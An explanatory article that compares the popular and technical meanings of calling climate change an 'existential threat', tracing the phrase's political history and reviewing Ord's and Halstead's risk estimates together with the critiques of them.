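# Climate change as an "existential threat": the popular phrase and the technical term

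## Two meanings of "existential" and how the climate phrase spread

Politicians, activists and judges often call climate change an "existential threat". In ordinary English, the phrase means a danger to the existence of something that matters, such as a country, a way of life or a species. Researchers who study the worst disasters humanity could face use "existential" only for events that would kill everyone or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Most of them judge climate change unlikely to cause such an event. So two people can agree on how much the planet will warm and how many people will suffer, but disagree on whether the threat is existential.

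In September 2023 US President Joe Biden told reporters in Hanoi that global warming was "the only existential threat humanity faces" and more frightening than nuclear war, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *'The danger is global warming and not war'* (2023). John Halstead reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a book-length report on whether climate change could destroy humanity's future. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* gives his best guess for the indirect risk as roughly 1 in 100,000 and includes the remark "I struggle to get the risk above 1 in 1,000". Indirect risk here means harm from wars, state failure or other disasters that warming makes more likely, rather than from the changed climate itself.

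Biden's exact words are a little unclear. Informed Comment (2023), a political blog, printed a longer version in which Biden tied the threat to warming of more than 1.5 degrees within ten years (he first said twenty). That version also does not make clear whether Biden thought warming was the only existential threat or just the only one worse than nuclear war. He did not predict on either reading that everyone would die, which is the kind of outcome for which Halstead gave a numerical estimate.

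### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the technical concept in a 2002 paper on human extinction. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His 2013 definition keeps both outcomes, but specifies that the extinction must be premature and that the potential is for "desirable future development".

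*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) shortened this definition, describing existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It doesn't need to mention extinction separately, since an extinct species has no potential left. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, and an existential risk is the chance of one. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, puts the existential risk from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century.

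Ord describes three kinds of outcome that would qualify:

- **Extinction.** Every human dies.
- **Unrecoverable collapse.** Civilisation breaks down across the globe and the survivors never rebuild it. If their descendants managed to rebuild after a thousand years, the collapse would not count, however many people it had killed.
- **A permanently bad world.** People survive, perhaps with advanced technology, but they are stuck in a failed society with no way out. A global dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow is the usual example.

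Ord deliberately sets a high bar, excluding "new dark ages" for humanity or the natural world, "terrible though they would be". A wider term, global catastrophic risk, covers the chance of a worldwide disaster that kills a large share of people or breaks essential systems, whether or not humanity recovers. The boundary between the two terms is less settled than Ord's wording suggests. Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022), in *The existential risk space of climate change*, observe that existential risk can be a subset of global catastrophic risk or a synonym for it.

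Ord reserves "existential" for permanent losses because humanity's future could be very long. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, enough time for millions of generations. Humanity would lose nearly all of that future in a disaster it never recovered from, but only a small part in one it did. Someone who cares mainly about people alive this century has much less reason to limit the word to permanent losses, which is one reason people disagree about its use.

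### Competing versions of the technical concept

Philosophers have not settled on one definition either. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examines the proposed definitions and finds problems with most of them.

A definition based on extinction alone has to specify premature extinction, since humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. It also has to allow for successors, since nothing need have gone wrong if humans evolved into another species with comparable intelligence and feeling. With these changes, Greaves arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", but rejects it as too narrow because it leaves out events that would be about as bad without killing everyone. In one of Greaves's three examples, extreme warming permanently and massively cuts the number of people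 the Earth can support without bringing the date of extinction any closer.

Greaves prefers a definition in terms of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Write V for the expected value of the future as things stand, V(C) for its expected value if some event C happened, and V(X) for its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe when

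V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X)),

where α is some large fraction. Greaves would accept 90 percent for α, and thinks 50 percent reasonable too.

The choice of α matters for climate change. Suppose warming left the Earth able to support only 40 percent as many people as it otherwise would, for as long as humanity lasted, with each person living as well as before. If the value of the future is the sum of everyone's welfare, the future would lose 60 percent of its value. That loss would be an existential catastrophe if α is 50 percent, but not if α is 90 percent.

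Ord's and Bostrom's term "potential" is also hard to define. If it means the value of the best future that remains possible, hardly anything reduces it much, because hardly anything makes a good future strictly impossible. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that has a 1 percent chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. The best future is still possible, so potential in this sense has barely fallen, yet the takeover seems like a clear case of existential catastrophe. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly defined, amounts to expected value.

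Definitions can also differ in whether they judge an event by what humanity in fact loses or by what it should expect to lose. If actual loss is what matters, nobody living through a collapse could be sure whether it was an existential catastrophe, because that would depend on whether their distant descendants recovered. If expected loss is what matters, a collapse with very poor odds of recovery counts from the start. Greaves leans towards expected loss. However, new evidence can change what people should expect without causing any damage. For example, discovering that a dictatorship is permanent should make people far more pessimistic, but the discovery did not cause the damage. So Greaves asks what an event would cause, and sets aside what it would reveal about damage already done.

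All these versions define "very bad" by comparison with premature extinction, a choice Greaves admits is controversial. On some views in population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how to value creating new lives, the absence of future people is not an enormous loss.

Greaves also concedes in a footnote that many events the broad technical definition covers "are not obviously about the existence of anything". People under a permanent dictatorship, for example, still exist. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that another word would suit the concept better, but keeps "existential" for continuity with earlier work.

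### The dictionary sense

*Dictionary.com chooses 'existential' as word of the year* (2019), an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives the site's first definition of "existential" as "of or relating to existence" and its second as relating to existentialism, the philosophy of individual choice that people associate with Jean-Paul Sartre. The word dates from 1685. In the first, older sense, an existential threat puts the existence of a particular thing at stake, and the speaker or the context has to make clear what that thing is.

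The full phrase is much younger. People began to attach "threat" to "existential" only near the end of the twentieth century, and the phrase caught on after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to the environmental news site Grist. Its article *Climate change is a catastrophe. But is it an 'existential threat'?* (Osaka and Yoder, 2020) gives both meanings. Simon Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told the reporters that the "archetype of an existential risk is human extinction". Beard was not dismissing climate change by explaining the term this way. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat*, he and his colleague Haydn Belfield explained why it might make sense to study climate change as an existential threat.

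Daniel Swain, a climate scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, used both senses in an interview with Grist. He said he did not think climate change was an existential threat to humanity, but that it was one "to specific demographics of people and to specific species and ecosystems". The R Street Institute's *Climate change is and is not an existential risk* makes the same distinction. It reports no evidence that climate change threatens humanity's existence, but says that up to half of the Earth's species face extinction.

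The table below applies three tests to four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Extinction only | Loss of humanity's potential | Threat to something's existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low-lying state disappears | No | No | Yes: the state |
| A billion people die and the world recovers | No | No | Yes: the people who die, and any community that dies with them |
| Civilisation collapses for good | No | Yes | Yes: civilisation |
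| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes: the species |

Almost all of the quarrel over climate change is about the outcomes in the first two rows. Someone using the dictionary sense can call both existential without getting the science wrong, but under Ord's definition neither qualifies, even though one is a disaster that would kill more people than any war in history. The two technical tests give different answers for the third row, so even for researchers, "climate change will not kill everyone" does not by itself settle the question.

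The second row depends heavily on the word "recovers". If a billion deaths left the world permanently poorer or worse governed, Greaves's definition might count the event after all. As for the first row, a country could lose its land to the sea and still exist in law, even if its people had to leave. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, found in July 2025 that a state which loses one of its constituent elements does not necessarily lose its statehood, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

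### Island states: the death of a nation

The leaders of small island countries were the first to describe climate change as a threat to existence, before they had the phrase "existential threat". In 1987 the president of the Maldives, Maumoon Abdul Gayoom, told the United Nations General Assembly that a two-metre rise in sea level would virtually submerge all 1,190 of the country's islands. "That would be the death of a nation," he said, according to the text on the Maldives President's Office site. His fear stemmed partly from that April, when high waves had flooded a quarter of the urban land in the capital, Malé, and swept away 30 percent of the land the country had reclaimed over the previous seven years. Gayoom called the Maldives "an endangered nation" and also spoke of threats to "the very survival of man", so his speech made both the national and the global claim.

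Two years later the Maldives hosted the first international conference of small states on sea-level rise. According to the Maldives President's Office, the conference called for a working group, which grew into the Alliance of Small Island States, the bloc that negotiates for these countries.

The language grew stronger before the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009. That September, island leaders warned the General Assembly that their countries' "very existence may be at stake", according to UN News' *Ahead of Copenhagen talks, small island nations sound alarm at UN* (2009). According to a United Nations record of the debate, the Maldives' president said that failure at Copenhagen would "sign the death warrant for the 300,000 Maldivians". By November the phrase itself was in print, in a report by the news agency Inter Press Service on the small island states' warning that global warming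 "poses an existential threat to their very existence". The redundant wording is the reporter's, and it refers to the existence of the states themselves.

### Activists and the 2020 primaries

The phrase spread to wealthy countries about a decade later, where it came to describe a threat to humanity or "our future" rather than to a named country. Huggel and colleagues point to Extinction Rebellion, a British protest movement, and the Sunrise Movement, an American youth group, whose members describe climate change as an existential threat to themselves and to humanity. Extinction Rebellion's name contains the strongest version of the claim, but Huggel and colleagues interpret the movement's use of "existential" as mostly a demand for fundamental social and economic change, in the spirit of the slogan "system change not climate change". Research on these activists is still thin, so this interpretation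 is plausible but not well established.

In February 2019 Bernie Sanders, a senator then seeking the Democratic nomination for US president, called climate change "an existential crisis" at a town hall. Lookups of "existential" on Dictionary.com rose by more than 179 percent. They also jumped after the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg, then sixteen, used the word about the climate, and in December the company made it the word of the year, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Oxford Dictionaries chose "climate emergency". But lookups of "existential" rose much more, by over 1,000 percent, after a June speech in which Biden called President Donald Trump an existential threat to America. Dictionary.com gave percentages without the underlying counts, so the figures don't show how many people looked the word up.

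That October, Sanders used "existential threat" in a televised Democratic debate. FactCheck.org issued a correction, writing that scientists "do not envision that climate change will obliterate all people on the planet". Critics responded with jokes, which Common Dreams' *FactCheck.org Ridiculed for Claiming Sanders Use of 'Existential' Misleading* (2019) reported approvingly. Grist quoted one person on Twitter who wrote that climate change would "only MOSTLY eliminate human life". FactCheck.org was right about extinction, but it assumed that Sanders meant extinction, which the word alone could not show.

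By early 2020 Elizabeth Warren, Pete Buttigieg and Biden were using the phrase in the primary campaign, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, were using it too, according to Osaka and Yoder. When Grist asked about 240 people on Twitter what it meant to call climate change an existential threat, about half said that humans could be wiped out. A quarter took it to mean a change in how people live, and a smaller group thought it signalled only that the speaker took the problem seriously. Grist fairly called its poll "wildly unscientific", but a phrase with one clear meaning would be unlikely to produce such a split.

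### Heads of government, scientists and the world court

The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, told the World Economic Forum in 2020 that climate change was a matter of survival, and Biden, by then president, called it the "existential crisis of our time" at a leaders' summit in April 2021. Huggel and colleagues cite both examples and also checked the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The word "existential" does not appear in the panel's fifth assessment, from 2013 and 2014. In the 2022 volume on impacts it appears in three contexts, none of them a claim about human extinction: sea-level rise on small islands and low-lying coasts, losses that communities cannot avoid by adapting, and relocations that cost people their sense of place, identity or citizenship.

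The phrase reached the International Court of Justice through a case that a group of Pacific island students started and the government of Vanuatu championed (Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere, 2025, *ICJ*). In March 2023 the General Assembly, without a vote, asked the Court what international law obliges states to do about greenhouse gas emissions. The judges delivered their advisory opinion on 23 July 2025.

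Near the start of the opinion, in the official United Nations text, the judges note that many participants described a threat to their populations, territories and cultures and, for some, "the very existence of their State". They then list flooding, stronger storms and droughts, displacement, species loss and disease, and write that these consequences "underscore the urgent and existential threat posed by climate change". The judges use the word as the islands do, but on a larger scale. In the closing pages they go further and call climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions that imperils all forms of life".

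Read literally, that last clause is stronger than anything Biden said in Hanoi. But the judges did not estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent collapse, and they relied mainly on the IPCC, whose reports use "existential" for threats to islands, communities and identities. The sentence comes just before the formal conclusions, in a passage about the limits of what law can do. The conclusions, which set out countries' obligations to one another, do not contain the word.

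## Why Ord and Halstead think an existential catastrophe from climate change is unlikely

Unlike the judges, Ord, in *The Precipice*, and Halstead, in his 2022 report *Climate Change & Longtermism*, estimated the risk numerically, and both estimates were small. They ask how much carbon people will burn, how hot that will make the planet, and whether anything at those temperatures could kill everyone or stop civilisation from ever recovering. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since Halstead did some of the research for the climate section of Ord's book.

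### Ord's 1 in 1,000

Ord estimates the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes together, most of it from artificial intelligence (1 in 10) and engineered pandemics (1 in 30). For a slow process like warming, the estimate includes any catastrophe whose point of no return falls within the century, even if the catastrophe itself comes later. Ord says these rough judgements should have the right order of magnitude, but each could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 1 in 300 to 1 in 3,000 for climate change.

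Ord found very few ways that heat could wipe out humanity. Even after 20°C of warming, he argued, many coasts and some highlands would stay cool enough for people to survive and civilisation to continue, though he thought such a world would be an unprecedented tragedy. The only known mechanisms left were two extreme processes in which warming causes more warming, the moist greenhouse and the runaway greenhouse. Halstead also attributes the 1 in 1,000 estimate largely to these processes.

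Ord separately treats climate change as a risk factor, something that raises the chance of existential catastrophe from other causes. He measures a risk factor by how much lower total existential risk would be without it. With X for an existential catastrophe,

contribution = Pr(X, with the factor as it stands) − Pr(X, with the factor at its minimum).

A hotter world might have more tension between great powers, for example, and a war between them might end with the use of engineered diseases. Effects like this could easily outweigh the direct risk. If climate change were responsible for just 1 percent of Ord's total of 1 in 6, its contribution would be 1 in 600, which is more than the 1 in 1,000 he assigns to climate change itself. (The 1 percent is only an illustration.)

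### Ord's 2024 update

In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord concluded that the existential risk from climate change had fallen, but he did not give a new estimate.

Emissions were part of the reason. Climate scientists had been using four standard pathways, numbered by the strength of the greenhouse effect in 2100, and many of the most severe projections assumed the highest, RCP8.5. Ord thinks it is now clear that the world is not on that path and is heading between the lowest two, RCP2.6 and RCP4.5.

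The other part was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The doubling alone would cause about 1.2°C of warming. Feedbacks, such as extra water vapour and changes in cloud, add an amount that is hard to estimate. When Ord wrote his book, the IPCC gave a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C, which had barely changed in forty years. "Likely" meant a two-thirds chance, so there was about a 1 in 6 chance that the true value was higher. In its latest assessment the IPCC narrowed the range to 2.5–4°C and put the chance of a value below 5°C at 95 percent.

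The middle of the range hardly moved, so the forecast for a typical outcome is about the same. But existential risk comes mostly from the worst outcomes, and a narrower range makes those less likely. It also makes the best outcomes less likely, which is bad news for most purposes but has little effect on the chance of extinction.

A rough calculation shows how the two changes combine. Each doubling of carbon dioxide causes about the same amount of warming, so

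eventual warming ≈ climate sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ 280),

where 280 parts per million (ppm) is the level before industrialisation. RCP8.5 reaches about 900 ppm in 2100, or 1.7 doublings. With a sensitivity of 4.5°C, the top of the old likely range, the planet would eventually warm by 7.6°C. RCP4.5 reaches about 550 ppm, just under one doubling, and with a sensitivity of 4°C the answer is 3.9°C. So the bad case, the one with about a 1 in 6 chance of something worse, is roughly half as hot as it was. Most of the drop comes from emissions, since switching pathway while keeping the old sensitivity already brings the figure down to 4.4°C. The formula leaves out other greenhouse gases and assumes that concentrations stay at their 2100 level, so it is only good for comparisons.

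Ord points out that people lowered the emissions risk by acting on it, whereas scientists only revised their estimate of the climate's sensitivity. If the new range is right, the climate was never as sensitive as the old upper values allowed.

### From emissions to damage in Halstead's report

Halstead works through the same steps in much more detail. He takes RCP4.5 as the most likely pathway on current policy. He also argues that there is less fuel to burn than many climate scientists assumed. Estimates of recoverable fossil fuel run from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. Some studies assumed 5 or even 10 trillion, but they included coal that nobody could get out of the ground. For comparison, fossil fuels and cement released about 0.43 trillion tonnes between 1750 and 2017. To burn all 3 trillion, people would need much better technology for extracting coal and would have to keep using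 it for centuries, while progress in clean energy slowed dramatically.

On current policy, Halstead puts the most likely warming at about 2.7°C and the chance of 4°C at around 5 percent. The chance of 6°C, which once seemed to be above 10 percent, is now well below 1 percent. If people burned all fossil fuels, the most likely warming would be 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C.

The damage from warming is harder to estimate than the warming itself. Economic models that add up harm sector by sector put the cost of 4°C of warming at around 5 percent of world output. Models that work from overall statistics sometimes give about 25 percent. Halstead trusts the sector-by-sector models more, though he concedes that they leave out tipping points and possible effects on economic growth. He expects the average person to be richer and eat more than today even at 4°C, because technology and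 farming will keep improving. He also expects the worst damage in poor countries near the equator, where many people may be worse off than they are now.

The tipping points that worry him most could do far more harm than these averages suggest. If the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards collapsed, the monsoons in India and West Africa would probably weaken. In the models, the chance of such a collapse at 4°C of warming is 1–5 percent, which he thinks is probably too low. The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea levels by about 5 metres in a century. Either collapse would be a disaster for very large numbers of people, but neither would come close to killing everyone. He estimates that warming would have to exceed 20°C to wipe out food production in the main growing regions, although there is little research on how farming would fare with more than 4.4°C of warming.

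### Could people trigger a runaway greenhouse?

In a moist greenhouse, the atmosphere becomes so hot and humid that the planet gradually loses its water to space. The usual threshold is an average surface temperature of 67°C, compared with 15°C today. In a runaway greenhouse, which Venus probably went through, water vapour traps so much heat that the oceans evaporate completely and the surface reaches about 1,300°C.

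Halstead argues that people cannot cause a runaway greenhouse effect on Earth. Burning all 3 trillion tonnes of recoverable carbon would raise carbon dioxide to about 1,600 ppm, and a runaway would need at least 3,000 ppm. That threshold is pessimistic. It is close to the 3,300 ppm at which a 2014 model by Ramses Ramirez and colleagues almost produced a runaway, on what they called "the most alarmist assumptions possible". Other modellers put the threshold for a moist or runaway greenhouse much higher, from just over 10,000 ppm to the equivalent of 140,000 ppm.

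A study by Max Popp and colleagues seems to contradict this. They found a moist greenhouse at only 1,500 ppm, a concentration we could reach. But they modelled a planet covered entirely by an ocean 50 metres deep. Adjusting for that raises the threshold to about 4,400 ppm, and Popp told Halstead that the paper does not imply that even 4,000 ppm would cause a moist greenhouse on the real Earth.

The argument therefore depends on geology as much as on atmospheric physics. If 10 trillion tonnes were recoverable, burning them would raise carbon dioxide above 5,000 ppm, and the comparison would no longer rule out a runaway greenhouse effect.

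The argument also depends on models of hot, steamy atmospheres, which scientists understand poorly. Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson concluded in 2012 that a full runaway greenhouse was unlikely to be possible even in principle, but they could not completely rule out a jump to a much hotter climate. One researcher told Halstead that burning all the fossil fuel would carry a 10 percent chance of a moist or runaway greenhouse. Halstead thinks that figure is too high but uses it in his calculations anyway. He also suggests that the models could be wrong in the other direction, if carbon dioxide is protecting the world from an unexpected ice age. That might affect whether emissions raise or lower the total risk, but it doesn't make a runaway greenhouse less likely.

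### Hot climates in the past

The Earth has been much hotter than it is now expected to get. During the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, a burst of warming about 56 million years ago, temperatures were 17°C above pre-industrial levels and carbon dioxide was above 2,000 ppm. In the middle of the Cretaceous, temperatures were 20°C above pre-industrial levels. There were no ice caps then, so Halstead argues that if melting permafrost or seabed methane could set off runaway warming, it should have happened. The Sun is slightly brighter now, but that adds only about 0.6°C.

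This is good evidence that warming of 7°C, or even 10°C, would not sterilise the planet. It's weaker evidence about the effects of rapid warming, because the temperature records have gaps of about 4,000 years between samples, so a jump that took a century would not show up. It also doesn't show that people could farm in such a climate, because there were no humans in the Eocene. Halstead acknowledges both problems. He also notes that rapid warming coincided with ecological disasters before the Cretaceous, which began 145 million years ago. He discusses the theory that these disasters were caused by conditions peculiar to the time when most land formed the single continent of Pangaea.

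### Halstead's figures for direct risk

Halstead turns all this into three simple models. Each multiplies the chance of extreme emissions by the chance that everyone dies as a result.

| What would kill everyone | Chance of the emissions | Chance of extinction if they happen | Risk over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moist or runaway greenhouse | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 million |
| Warming of about 10°C | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 million |
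| Sudden warming from loss of cloud | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200,000 |

In the first two rows, the emissions come from burning all recoverable fossil fuel. The third row is based on a 2019 paper by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, in which the low clouds that shade much of the ocean break up once carbon dioxide passes about 1,200 ppm. That would add 8°C, probably over years to decades, to the 5°C the world would already have warmed. Scientists disagree about whether this would happen, so Halstead gives it a 50 percent chance.

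He makes the models pessimistic on purpose. He doubts that 10°C of warming would cause extinction, but in the second row he assumes it would. His best guess is that if the cloud were lost, billions of people would starve and civilisation would survive "greatly diminished". A world like that, lasting for tens of thousands of years, might well be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition. The third row counts this outcome as extinction, so the 1 in 200,000 already includes it.

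Because of these results, he says he struggles to get the direct risk above 1 in 100,000. The risk over the next hundred years would be lower, plausibly by a factor of ten or more, because burning all the fuel would take around 400 years.

The result depends almost entirely on the first column of numbers, which are the least secure. The 1 in 500,000 comes from Halstead's own back-of-the-envelope model. From published projections, he concludes only that the chance of burning 3 trillion tonnes by 2100 is well below 1 percent. Combining 1 percent as an upper limit with the 10 percent chance of a runaway gives a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, which happens to be Ord's estimate. The enormous gap between the two men's estimates therefore has little to do with physics. It comes mainly from Halstead's very high confidence about how energy technology and politics will develop over centuries.

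### Halstead's figures for indirect risk

Halstead thinks the most plausible route to an indirect catastrophe begins with failed harvests in poor countries. The failed harvests lead to civil conflict, which makes war between states more likely. Wars between great powers matter most for humanity's future because great powers have the most destructive weapons.

He finds each link fairly weak. Researchers agree that climate has so far been a much smaller cause of civil war than poverty or weak government, though they disagree sharply about the future. He finds it hard to see how warming could be an important cause of war between the United States and either China or Russia. It could play a larger part in a war between India and either Pakistan or China, but he thinks other causes matter much more there too.

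His best guess for the indirect risk is 1 in 100,000, and his rough ceiling is 1 in 1,000. This hundredfold gap gives some idea of how uncertain he is. He warns that his model may look more precise than it is, because there is essentially no research on many of its inputs. Even so, his best guess for the indirect risk is between two and fifty times his estimates of the direct risk, so his overall view depends mostly on the indirect risk, which has the least evidence behind it.

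An indirect risk of 1 in 100,000 is also very low by the standard of Ord's risk factors. If total existential risk is 1 in 6, as Ord thinks, climate change would account for less than 0.01 percent of it. Even a risk of 1 in 1,000 would account for only 0.6 percent.

### What both still say in favour of climate action

Neither man thinks a low existential risk is a reason to do less about climate change. Halstead calls it one of the most important problems in the world, says people have a clear moral responsibility to reduce emissions, and wants governments and companies to spend more. He helped set up a fund that has moved millions of dollars to climate charities. He also worries that a very hot planet would make it harder to rebuild after another disaster. His argument is about where an extra dollar or career would do the most good. He estimates that society spends about $1 trillion on climate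 change, including about $10 billion a year from philanthropists, and thinks engineered viruses, advanced AI and nuclear war get far too little by comparison.

Ord's recommendations in *The Precipice* include more research into clean energy, American re-entry into the Paris Agreement, and further study of whether a runaway or moist greenhouse is possible. In his update, he said the world's current path "isn't great news", since many people had hoped for faster cuts.

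### How the inputs look in 2026

Halstead's central forecast has held up well. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), a November assessment of governments' policies, projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 on current policies, the same as his figure. The UN's latest Emissions Gap Report, from October, projects just under 2.8°C on current policies and 2.1°C if countries meet every pledge and net-zero target, according to Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to it. The current-policies projection was 3.1°C in the 2024 edition and 2.8°C in the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), though 0.1°C of that drop came from a change in method.

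Ord's expectation that policy would get stronger has proved less accurate. Climate Action Tracker finds that collective progress has stalled for five years. *World goes over climate cliff* (Beament, 2026) reports that the tracker's warming projection was 2.7°C from 2021 to 2024, dipped to 2.6°C in 2025 and has now gone back up. Ord's path between the lowest two pathways now looks optimistic unless countries go beyond their current policies.

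In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed a law that ended or phased out many of the clean-energy tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act, which Halstead had cited as a sign of momentum. Rogelj says American rollbacks are the main reason that the UN's most optimistic projection is worse than last year's. But the effect on world temperature is modest. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American emissions target and net-zero goal from its projections adds 0.06–0.07°C.

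None of this puts the world back on RCP8.5. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were about the same as in 2024, and that they have grown by an average of 0.8 percent a year since 2016, down from 1.7 percent between 1990 and 2015. The newest scenarios differ from earlier ones mainly at the optimistic end. Even in the lowest pathway still available, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C by 2100, according to the UN summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

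The same summary says that five years of emissions at the current rate add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air. At that rate, people would take about 275 years to burn 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, and would have burned little more than a quarter of it by 2100. That supports Halstead's view that the extreme cases are very unlikely this century, though it is weaker evidence about later centuries.

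Climate sensitivity is less certain than the IPCC's narrower range might suggest. In 2023 the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues estimated it at about 4.8°C. If they are right, RCP4.5 would eventually lead to about 4.7°C of warming, far more than most governments are planning for. Warming would also reach 10°C at roughly 1,200 ppm of CO2, well before people had burned all the fossil fuels. But Halstead puts the chance of ever passing 1,200 ppm at about 1 in 100,000, so even if 10°C of warming were certain to kill everyone, the direct risk would rise only to about 1 in 100,000. It would be much higher only if he were also wrong about emissions.

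## Objections to the low estimates, and the replies

The dispute is only partly about emissions and temperatures. Many critics of Ord and Halstead accept similar forecasts of warming but doubt that anyone knows what that warming would do to modern societies. Others think Ord's figure is too high, and some object to how he and Halstead pose the question.

### Have researchers neglected the worst cases?

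In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and ten co-authors argued that scientists know too little about catastrophic warming to dismiss it. They proposed a research programme on how climate change might cause worldwide collapse or extinction, and called for an IPCC special report on the subject.

They set aside the usual definition of existential risk because it depends on what people value in the long term. Instead they defined levels of disaster mostly by the number of deaths:

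- **Global decimation risk** is the chance of losing at least 10 percent of the world's population, more than 800 million people today, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food.
- **Global catastrophic risk** is the same with a loss of 25 percent, or more than 2 billion people.
- **Extinction risk** is the chance that humanity dies out within a given period.

"Climate Endgame" concedes that its thresholds for global population loss are partly arbitrary. The 10 percent threshold marks a loss with historical precedent, and the 25 percent threshold marks one without. The paper also calls warming of 3°C or more by 2100 "extreme", a threshold only slightly above the 2.7°C now projected under current policies.

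"Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper, gives four reasons for concern. Climate change played a part in the fall of many past societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could weaken food supplies, economies and governments until they fail together. And it could stop people recovering from another disaster, since a climate that a stable world could manage might kill the survivors of a nuclear war.

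The paper supports its third reason with a projection of exposure to heat. In a scenario with fairly high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million now. Many of these places already have fragile governments. But the paper does not estimate the probability of collapse or extinction.

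Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed in a letter to the same journal, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, that such outcomes deserve study but denied that scientists neglect them. RCP8.5 and its successor account for about half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. They argued that a medium pathway, with 2.1–3.5°C of warming by 2100, was a more plausible bad case. Projected economic damage for that range is about 2–15 percent of world output, and even in a pessimistic economic scenario income per person more than doubles in most countries. They also warned that fear of catastrophe can do harm. In the 1960s and 1970s, mistaken forecasts of overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy.

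*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that counting emissions scenarios was a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. The world could reach the same temperatures with lower emissions if the climate responded more strongly than expected, or reach them after 2100. Moderate warming might also be catastrophic if societies were fragile enough.

The two sides counted different things. Kemp (2023) reports in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* that fewer than 10 percent of the temperature rises mentioned in IPCC reports are of 3°C or above, although more than 60 percent of IPCC authors in one survey expected at least that much by 2100. But many studies that never name a temperature use RCP8.5, which implies 4–5°C. There is plenty of research on how crops would fare in a very hot world, but very little on how the losses would spread through trade, finance and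 politics. That gap is a good reason to trust Halstead's figures less, but it does not show that they are too low.

Kemp and colleagues did offer one calculation. They listed five layers where disaster could strike: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and the way people react. If each layer had a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the layers were independent, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere would be

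1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5 percent.

The 99 percent is only an assumption, and the result is roughly five times the chance of disaster assumed for each layer. Assuming 99.999 percent instead would give 1 in 20,000. The formula also assumes that failure in a single layer is enough to cause disaster, but high emissions kill nobody unless the climate responds and people fail to cope. If disaster required all five layers to fail, and the failures were independent, the chance would be 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. The answer therefore depends on how much one failure raises the chance of the next.

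### Do separate estimates miss cascades?

Kemp illustrates such a chain of failures with a story set in 2075, when the world has warmed by 4°C. After a huge hurricane hits New York, NATO starts injecting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. International tension rises, and a nuclear war disables the cooling system. A few billion survivors then face 4.5°C of warming within decades, followed by new diseases and an escaped strain of smallpox. They never rebuild the industry needed to cool the planet again, and eventually the last person dies in New Zealand.

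In online exchanges about Halstead's report, Gideon Futerman, who studies existential risk, and several other critics argued that Halstead had followed a few simple pathways, mainly through war between great powers, and missed the way many moderate strains could combine. A society's existing weakness can matter as much as the size of the shock. Kemp's example is the Maya city-state of Caracol, which came through one drought with little damage but broke down during a similar one, when it was already suffering from war and inequality.

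Halstead replied that his report does follow chains of events leading to war, and he asked which pathway he had missed. He also thought the historical cases were weak evidence because the collapses were local, mostly followed cooling, and happened in societies where more than 90 percent of people worked on the land.

His other main reply was that the argument proves too much. If 2–4°C of warming could bring down civilisation through knock-on effects, so could antibiotic resistance, bad water pricing and many other damaging problems. The total risk would then be so high that it would be surprising that civilisation had survived this long. Engineered pandemics and advanced AI would have knock-on effects too, so he didn't think cascades were a reason to rank climate change above them.

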